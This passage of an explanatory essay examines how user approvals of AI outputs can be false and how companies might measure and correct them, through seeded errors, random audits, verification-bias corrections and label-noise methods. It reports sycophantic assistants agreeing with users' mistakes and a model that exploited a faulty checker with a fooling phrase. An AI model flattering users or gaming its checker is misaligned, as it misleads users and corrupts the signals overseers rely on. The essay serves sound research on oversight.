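User reactions also influenced the decision to release the update. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users in an A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, and OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. It released the update anyway, largely because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

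The episode offers some support for Cursor's argument. By the Sunday after the release, OpenAI could clearly see the problem from early usage and internal signals, including user feedback. A much larger group of users had helped expose a fault that the small test missed. But people can see flattery by reading the response, while the flaw in the payment code is invisible until something goes wrong.

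Liking flattery is also different from failing to check. Someone who gives a thumbs-up to extravagant praise may know exactly what they are rewarding, in which case the rating accurately records what they like and more checking would not change it. But a user who approves the faulty payment code would change their verdict on learning that it charges people twice, so theirs is a false approval caused by a lack of checking.

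By agreeing with a user's mistake, a sycophantic assistant can produce errors where the user is least likely to look for them. Suppose a developer says that a time-out always means the payment failed, and the assistant agrees and writes the code accordingly. The developer may like the agreement and also see no reason to consult the bank's documentation. OpenAI does not say in its posts how many of the ratings were of this kind, and most of the behaviour it describes was visible to users. The posts show that ratings can pull a model away from what its developers want, but they provide little evidence about checking, and none that users rated responses less carefully as they gained experience.

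OpenAI said it would revise its use of feedback to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Work by Slingshot AI, which makes the mental health chatbot Ash, suggests that this may not be enough to prevent sycophancy. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict 39 signals of user behaviour, from reactions in the next message to return visits days later. They then selected Ash's responses using different combinations of these predictions and tested the results on simulated users.

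Selecting only for user agreement produced 95% of the increase in predicted return visits that Slingshot's full combination of signals did. More generally, selecting for signals of a good relationship with the chatbot made the simulated users write shorter messages and express less distress, which Zhu and colleagues interpret as users disclosing less rather than feeling better. People may return to a chatbot because it agrees with them, so a delayed signal helps against false approvals only if errors come to light during the delay.

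Return visits were also hard to optimise directly, because a single response has little effect on whether someone comes back days later. But Slingshot's full combination increased retention in a live test.

### The missing measurement

The table compares the signals these companies used and what they checked them against.

| Product | Signal | When it arrives | What the company compared it with |
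|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | Accepted and rejected suggestions | At once | Nothing reported |
| Composer | Users' responses to the agent's work | Usually within an hour | Other user behaviour |
| Meta's AI characters | Thumbs-up, continued conversation | Within minutes | Annotators' preferences |
| Meta's chatbot | Heart emojis | Usually soon after the response | Return visits in the second week |
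| ChatGPT | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down | Usually soon after the response | Nothing reported |
| Ash | Reactions and return visits | From the next message to days later | Retention of real users |

None of these companies reports how often users approved wrong outputs, or whether that rate rose with experience. The omission matters more if heavy users supply much of the feedback. Suppose a tenth of users receive half of all outputs and approve 80% of the wrong ones, while everyone else approves 30%. The average user then approves 35% of wrong outputs, but users together approve 55%. A company that sampled its users equally would underestimate the errors in its training data.

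No public report measures the whole chain from reduced checking to a worse model. The closest is *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026), which describes an experiment with small models and simulated users. The models worked on tasks by day, and each night Kongsilp fine-tuned them on the attempts a judge had accepted. In one version, the judge was a separate model that read only the user's request and reaction.

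In a customer-service test, the simulated customers saw the conversation but not the database that the agent was supposed to change. The judge interpreted their reactions correctly, yet in 80% of the attempts it accepted, the agent had failed and the customer had thanked it anyway. Performance collapsed after training on the accepted attempts, but training only on attempts that had succeeded also lowered the overall score, so false approvals may not account for all of the damage.

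The link was clearer in a simulated online shop, where training on true successes raised the average score from 13 to about 62 out of 100. Across 97 two-week runs with various judges, models ended up with lower scores when more of their training examples were failures (a rank correlation of −0.81). In one condition, three of the five models each trained on one to three failed attempts on the first night, and their scores then fell to between 0 and 3. The shoppers knew these attempts had failed but thanked the assistant warmly for trying, and the judge wrongly counted their thanks as approval.

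In neither test did users check less as the model improved. The shoppers always knew the outcome and the customers never did.

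## Ways to measure and correct false approvals

A company cannot learn how many approvals are false by counting approvals. In the earlier example, users approved 99.1% of the later assistant's outputs although only 95% were right, because they approved 82% of the wrong ones. Users who caught every mistake would also approve 99.1% of outputs if the assistant were right 99.1% of the time. The company could not distinguish these two cases by collecting more approvals.

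*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves the stronger result that, under some conditions, watching everything a user chooses to do over time does not help either.

### What a user's choices cannot reveal

In their model, a user repeatedly chooses between options, which could be different coding assistants. Each option succeeds at a fixed rate that the user doesn't know, and the user gradually moves towards whatever seems to work. An unbiased user sees every result correctly. A biased user recognises a success with probability $u$ and mistakes a failure for a success with probability $v$. An option that really succeeds at the rate $\mu$ then appears to succeed at the rate

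$$\nu = u\mu + v(1-\mu).$$

If $u$ is 1 and $v$ is 0.82, an assistant that is right 95% of the time appears to the biased user to be right 99.1% of the time. That user will therefore behave exactly like an unbiased user whose assistant is right 99.1% of the time. An observer who sees only their choices cannot tell the two users apart better than chance, no matter how many choices they make. In simulations, classifiers that saw up to 800 choices per user were right 50% of the time. An observer who also saw the true results could learn which user was biased.

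The proof assumes that the bias is fixed, so $u$ and $v$ do not depend on what the user believes. It also assumes that both users start with the same beliefs and choose in the same way, and that the observer never learns the results. Users who check less after a run of successes break the first assumption, and it is an open question whether the observer could identify them from their choices alone.

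A company can test the last assumption because it has the outputs and can independently measure how many are right. Once it knows that the assistant is right 95% of the time, it can rule out the explanation that the user is unbiased and the assistant is better.

Biechy and colleagues also consider an observer who makes the user's chosen option fail several times in a row. This exposes confirmation bias, in which people dismiss failures more readily the surer they are that something works. An unbiased user switches after the failures, while a biased user who already trusts the option stays with it. In simulations, 16 forced failures in a row reliably separated the two kinds of user.

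The test cannot detect the fixed bias of a user who recognises every failure but overlooks some successes, because that user sees forced failures just as an unbiased user does. False approvals involve the opposite mistake, taking a failure for a success, and Biechy and colleagues leave open which interventions would expose a fixed bias of that kind. Forced failures seem promising, since a user with a $v$ of 0.82 would notice only 18% of them. But few real users would tolerate 16 failures in a row, and the researchers call for a strict ban on fabricating outcomes. They say safe tests should instead use verifiable counter-evidence, in low-stakes settings to which users have consented.

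### Planting known errors

A milder intervention is to place a few known errors among the outputs and count how many of them users approve. Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers did this with one dangerous command per person. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends such seeded errors for monitoring reviewers, and suggests that a reviewer who misses one could be given a break, a different task or retraining. If users approve 82 of 100 seeded errors, the false-approval rate is probably between 73% and 88%.

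Seeded errors, combined with a record of what people examined, can also show whether users fail to check or check and miss the error. Lijo's AI reviewer caught about a third of the planted wrong figures when it looked up one figure per brief, and all of them when it looked up nine, so its misses came from figures it had not looked up. Some of the spacecraft students missed faults in readings they had opened, so they would have needed a different remedy.

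The main weakness of this method is that planted errors may be easier or harder to catch than real ones. Suppose users catch 80% of obvious errors and 10% of hidden ones. If 80 of 100 planted errors are obvious, users will approve 34 of the 100. If only 20% of the assistant's real errors are obvious, users will approve 76% of all its real errors.

People who test AI reviewers of scientific papers face the same difficulty. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The AI systems together found 93. All seven they missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. The faulty payment code also has an omission, since it never checks whether the first charge went through. Litvak notes that nobody knows how the mix of planted errors compares with the mix in real papers.

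A company could plant mistakes that its model has made before and report the catch rate for each kind. That would help, but the company knows only about mistakes that somebody found, so the ones that are hardest to find would still be missing.

Planting too many errors can change the behaviour it is meant to measure. The baggage-search experiment showed that people find a larger share of targets when targets are common, so users who keep finding planted errors may start to check more carefully. To avoid an unrealistic number of errors in any one copy, *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) spread twelve planted errors over three copies of each paper. The AI systems also reviewed a clean copy, because planted errors alone can't measure false rejections.

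Seeded errors must not do real damage. Anthropic's vendor changed only the text of the permission prompt, but a company that planted a double-charge bug in a customer's code would have to remove it before the code ran. Mitchell and colleagues add that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance. Employers could use the results to judge staff, who might then learn to spot the planted errors without reviewing the rest of the work any better.

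### Checking a random sample of approvals

A company can measure false approvals without inventing errors by taking a random sample of approvals and checking whether each output is correct. The auditors need better evidence than the user had. For the payment code, they might simulate a slow bank, because someone who only reads the code could easily miss the same problem the user did.

Suppose auditors examine 500 of the later assistant's approvals and find 21 wrong outputs, or 4.2%. At that rate, the 991 approvals per 1,000 outputs would include about 42 false ones. If the auditors also confirm that all nine rejections were correct, then 42 of the 51 wrong outputs were approved, a false-approval rate of about 82% (95% interval roughly 75% to 87%). This estimate is about as precise as the one from 100 seeded errors and covers the errors the assistant actually makes, but it takes 500 careful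 reviews.

AI judges may not save much human labeling, because people must first measure the judge's own errors. Choi and colleagues compared using an AI judge with a simple random audit, across 56 pairings of a model with a judge. Only 6 pairings needed fewer human labels than the random audit for the same precision on a test of text questions, and none did on a test that included images.

### Why auditing only suspicious outputs misleads

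Auditing only rejections, complaints and approvals that look odd is an efficient way to find errors, but it gives a misleading estimate of how many errors users miss. Medical researchers call this problem verification bias, and Begg and Greenes published a correction for it in 1983.

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, explain verification bias with an invented example of 500 patients scanned for cancer. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among patients with biopsies, the scan appears to have detected 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But the 40 patients with normal scans who had biopsies represent all 400, so about 50 of the 400 probably have cancer. By the same reasoning, about 67 of the 100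 patients with abnormal scans probably have cancer. The scan therefore detected only about 67 of 117 cancers, or 57%.

A user's rejection, like an abnormal scan, prompts someone to investigate. Suppose users reject nine of every 1,000 outputs, and the company confirms that all nine were wrong. If it audited only those rejections, it would conclude that users catch every error. Suppose it also checks 50 random approvals and finds that two were wrong. Adding up the errors it has seen would suggest that users caught 9 of 11, or 82%. But the 50 approvals are a sample of 991, so the two errors represent about 40, and users caught 9 of about 49, or 18%.

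The correction becomes unreliable when the sample contains few missed errors. If the company samples 50 approvals, it has about a 12% chance of finding no errors, and then even the corrected catch rate would be 100%. If it found one error, the estimate would be 31%. Cronin and Vickers found similar jumps and concluded that the standard corrections are inadequate when missed cases are rare. This situation arises when a good assistant has inattentive users, so audits of approvals need to be large.

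The correction also assumes that nothing except the user's verdict affects which outputs get audited. If auditors pick the 50 strangest-looking approvals, scaling up their results will exaggerate strange errors and leave out polished ones. Choi and colleagues recommend dividing outputs into groups by the model's stated confidence, sampling at random within each group, and weighting each group's results by its size. This works even if the model's confidence is a poor guide to whether it is right. With 200 audited answers, the typical error in estimating one model's accuracy was 2.5 percentage points when audits were divided in proportion to group size and 4.6 points when every group received the same number.

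Auditors should also use the same method to check approved and rejected outputs. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* warns that using different reference tests for different patients can bias the result in either direction. The same could happen if auditors had experts review the rejected code but ran a routine test suite on the approved code.

### Estimating accuracy from the approval rate

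Once a company has measured how often its users err, it can work backwards from approvals to accuracy. If a share $\theta$ of outputs is right, users approve a share

$$a = (1-r)\theta + f(1-\theta) = f + J\theta,$$

where $f$ is the false-approval rate and $r$ the false-rejection rate. Therefore

$$\theta = \frac{a - f}{J}.$$

Epidemiologists use the same formula, published in 1978, to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, 2026).

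For the later assistant, $a$ is 0.991, $f$ is 0.82 and there are no false rejections, so $J$ is 0.18. The formula gives $0.171/0.18$, or 95%, which is correct. If the company instead used the 28% false-approval rate measured for the early version, it would get $0.711/0.72$, or 98.8%. It would believe that about one output in 80 was wrong when the real figure was one in 20. Because 98.8% looks plausible, only a new audit would expose the mistake.

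A small $J$ magnifies every other uncertainty too. If the company estimated the false-approval rate from 100 seeded errors, accuracy could be anywhere from about 92% to 97%. False rejections matter even more. If users wrongly rejected just 0.5% of correct outputs, the same approval rate would imply an accuracy of 97.7%, which halves the estimated number of errors. The company therefore needs to examine rejections as carefully as approvals. When $J$ is zero, the formula fails because the approval rate is the same whatever the accuracy.

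Edwards and colleagues give a real example of this fragility. In a survey in East Africa, 5.3% of 225 pregnant participants tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. Correcting for the test's errors lowered the estimated prevalence to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Much of the uncertainty arose because the study that measured the test's errors included only 32 people without HIV.

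The formula sometimes gives an impossible answer, which helps rule out wrong inputs. For example, a false-rejection rate of 2% would put the assistant's accuracy at 107%, so that rate cannot apply to these users.

Using one average false-approval rate can also mislead. In the earlier example of two coding styles, plain style A was right 90% of the time and tidy style B 80%, but users approved 92% of A and 98% of B. With each style's own error rates, the formula recovers the true 90% and 80%. The average false-approval rate across both styles is 67%, and applying it to each gives 76% for A and 94% for B. The company would still get the overall accuracy right, at 85%, but it would wrongly put B ahead of A by 18 percentage points, compared with 6 points using the raw approval rates.

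How often to repeat an audit depends on how quickly checking changes. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) tracks how the same people reviewed code from AI agents over time. Approval rates rose by 9.1 percentage points among 241 people reviewing code from GitHub's Copilot and by 3.8 points among 95 people reviewing code from Devin. Of the reviewers whose rate changed by at least five points, 65% approved more and 35% approved less. The paper favours habituation as the explanation, based on the effort reviewers put into comments, although better code would also have raised approval rates. Because some reviewers approved more and others less, a company cannot safely assume a steady decline in checking and adjust for it. It needs a fresh audit whenever it releases a new model, changes how users give approval, or sees a change in the approval rate.

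### Correcting the training labels

These estimates show how many approvals are false but not which ones. Training corrections either adjust for the average amount of error or try to find and replace the individual false labels.

Noise-corrected training applies the accuracy formula to each label, replacing $\tilde{y}$ with $(\tilde{y} - f)/J$. For the later assistant's users, an approval then counts as 1 and a rejection as about −4.6. Users approve wrong outputs 82% of the time, so the corrected labels for those outputs average zero, which is the correct value. But the training signal then depends on nine heavily weighted rejections per 1,000 outputs. Gupta and Joshi note that this correction becomes noisier as $J$ shrinks.

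They also describe a version of the correction that needs only the false-rejection rate, which a second checker can estimate from about a tenth of the rejections. This version raised one model's score from 20.4 to 31.2 when an automatic checker was rejecting right answers because of their format, but the gains with naturally faulty checkers were only 1.2 to 2.8 points. Users who don't check mostly make the opposite mistake of approving wrong answers. This version also failed on Zhu and Kang's answer keys made from the model's own errors.

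*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Bukharin, Hong and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that works without known error rates. It gives each training example an adjustable term that can account for a surprising label, with a penalty that keeps most of these terms at zero. The method adds almost no computation, and it outperformed standard training on simulated robot tasks, including one set-up in which simulated people judged mainly by the most recent moments.

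This method is poorly suited to false approvals for two reasons. Its guarantee requires the number of wrong labels to grow more slowly than the data, but users who keep missing 82% of the errors produce about 41 false approvals in every 1,000 outputs, however much data they label. The adjustable term also takes effect only when a label conflicts with the reward model's scores. If the reward model has already learned to score tidy retry loops highly, another approval of one will match its scores, and the term will have no effect.

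Reweighting methods address a different fault in implicit feedback, which is that many satisfied users do nothing. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, estimate how likely each response was to prompt an action such as copying, and use this to work out how many uncopied responses people probably liked. On one dataset with simulated copying, their reward model explained 79% of the variation in true preferences, compared with 55% for a model that counted every uncopied response as bad. But the method assumes that users truly preferred every response they copied, so it would not correct false approvals. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that positive feedback can be wrong and leave that problem to later work.

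Other methods use a trained model to find wrong labels in its training data. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, examine which parts of a network each training example would change. A cat image labeled "dog" tends to have a different pattern from images of real dogs, even after the network has learned the wrong label. The method flags an example if another label fits its pattern better, and takes 14 to 27 seconds to examine 5,000 images. Retraining without the flagged examples improved accuracy by 11.5 percentage points on average in 22 tests on images.

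Most of the errors this method misses are between easily confused categories. On one set of human labels, it found 54% of errors between broad groups of objects but only 28% of those within a group. Approving plausible code with one wrong assumption is probably more like an error within a group. The method also compares each example with others in its class, but almost all the later assistant's outputs are in the "approved" class, leaving only nine rejections per 1,000 as examples of wrong code. Li and colleagues tested the method on classification tasks, not on users' verdicts about a model's outputs.

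Among remedies for errors that match the model's own, targeted external verification has the best evidence. Gupta and Joshi report that rechecking the labels was the only remedy that worked on wrong answer keys. They also report that in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, obtaining correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented the collapse when the researchers chose the problems carefully, but not when they chose at random. In a third study, the model's most common answer was used in training only if a computer could prove it, and the model did about as well as it did with correct labels (an average of 35.4 against 35.6 across nine tests).

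Random sampling is best for measuring false approvals, while targeted checks are best for removing them. With equal numbers of outputs in styles A and B, checking 200 random approvals would find about 21 errors, while checking 200 in style B would find about 37. But the company first has to know that style B hides errors, which it would learn from a random audit. Verification also has to be frequent if the model can exploit the feedback. In one arithmetic experiment, a trusted checker had to supply the rewards at every second step to prevent collapse, and even then the model kept writing the phrase that fooled the faulty checker.

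Delayed outcomes take less effort to collect, because users supply them in the course of their work. Suppose developers discover 60% of the later assistant's missed errors within three months and revert the code, but also revert 2% of correct outputs because their plans have changed. About 16 of the 41 false approvals would remain, and 19 correct outputs would be mislabeled. Wrong labels would fall only from 41 to 35, but $J$ would rise from 0.18 to about 0.65.

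The remaining false approvals would be the errors that take longest to appear, such as the double charge. Three-month-old labels also come from a model that the company may have updated hundreds of times since, if it trains as often as Cursor does. Such labels are better suited to training a reward model or correcting an audit than to updating the assistant every few hours. Cursor measures whether edits survive but does not report how well survival predicts correct code.

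A company could also discard approvals that show no sign of checking. If it could identify unchecked outputs perfectly, it would keep 200 of the later version's 1,000 outputs. Users approved 191 of these, including one that was wrong, and $J$ would be 0.9. In practice, some people open a file without reading it properly. If 30% of the unchecked outputs also showed signs of checking, the company would keep 440 outputs, and $J$ would be only 0.41. It would fall further if users looked at errors without noticing them. The remaining data would also over-represent the kinds of work people tend to check.

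Mitchell and colleagues suggest signals that could help identify false approvals, such as reviews that get faster while approval rates stay the same, or reviewers who stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. These signals have not been tested as filters. Keeping only labels on which several people agree would not be a good substitute. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) points out that agreement checks do not remove a bias that people share because they work under the same conditions.

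| Remedy | Cost | Main weakness with false approvals | Result on errors that follow the model's own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise-corrected training | Regular audits to measure error rates | Average rates hide differences between kinds of output | Failed |
| Treating wrong labels as outliers | Almost none | Ignores errors that the reward model shares | Not tested by Bukharin and colleagues |
| Reweighting implicit feedback | A second prediction model | Assumes that every positive signal is correct | Not tested by Wang and colleagues |
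| Finding wrong labels in a trained model | Seconds per 5,000 images | Misses easily confused cases | Not tested by Li and colleagues |
| Targeted verification | Expert time or reliable tests | Needs to know where errors hide | Worked in several studies |
| Delayed outcomes | Months of waiting | Misses errors that stay hidden | No result from Cursor |
| Discarding unchecked approvals | Most of the data | Looking is not the same as checking | Mitchell and colleagues only propose signals |

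### Getting users to check again

Correcting labels would matter less if users caught more errors. Letting people experience a failure has the best experimental support, since one early mistake by the spacecraft aid made students much less likely to accept a later one. But people tend to learn to watch only for the kind of failure they saw, so a company that wants developers to test for slow connections should show them a failure caused by a slow connection, not a spelling mistake.

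Seeded errors could encourage more careful checking if the product revealed them straight after the user's decision. But users who have just seen one may be more careful for their next few approvals, so measuring those approvals would understate how often other users approve errors. A company could avoid this by measuring false approvals in a separate group of users. *Habituation at the Gate* suggests a less intrusive approach, showing reviewers their own approval rates next to the defects later found in the code. It bases this suggestion on the trend it found and did not test whether the approach works.

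Another approach is to ask for fewer reviews. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who gets tired, and finds that safety is highest when an agent refers only some of its actions to a person. Anthropic's catch rates allow a rough estimate of the possible gain. Suppose a filter sends users only the riskiest tenth of commands, which contains 80% of the dangerous ones. If users caught 17% of the dangerous commands they saw, they would stop 13.6% of all dangerous commands, compared with 5% if they reviewed everything at the late-session catch rate. Most dangerous commands would still get through, and the estimate assumes that the number of prompts caused the drop in catch rate, which Anthropic's study did not establish.

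Companies already favour asking people to review fewer actions. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Microsoft has argued that agents should refer only high-impact or uncertain actions to people, and Anthropic and Perplexity have described approval fatigue as a central weakness. Reviewing a plan before the agent starts is one way to reduce the number of decisions, and Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than commands. But approval of a plan should not be recorded as approval of the code that follows. Actions that nobody reviews should have no label, because counting them as approvals would undo the training benefit of asking for fewer decisions.

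Products can also make approval take more effort. Mitchell and colleagues list options such as having users write down their own answer before they see the AI's, or asking users what assumption their approval depends on. They cite early evidence that users may dislike systems that reduce overreliance, which gives companies a reason not to build them. Making rejection easier burdens users less, and some trial evidence supports it. Beck's annotators approved fewer wrong figures when they did not have to type in a correction, although they also rejected more correct ones.

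Making checks quicker avoids much of this conflict because more checks become worth a user's time. In the earlier example, a five-minute check was worth the time only if more than about 9% of outputs were wrong, so users had good reason to stop checking an assistant with a 5% error rate. If a ready-made test of the payment code cut the check to one minute and still caught 90% of errors, checking would be worthwhile whenever more than about 2% of outputs were wrong. The test would have to come from a source other than the assistant, because the assistant might build the same wrong assumption about time-outs into both the code and the test.
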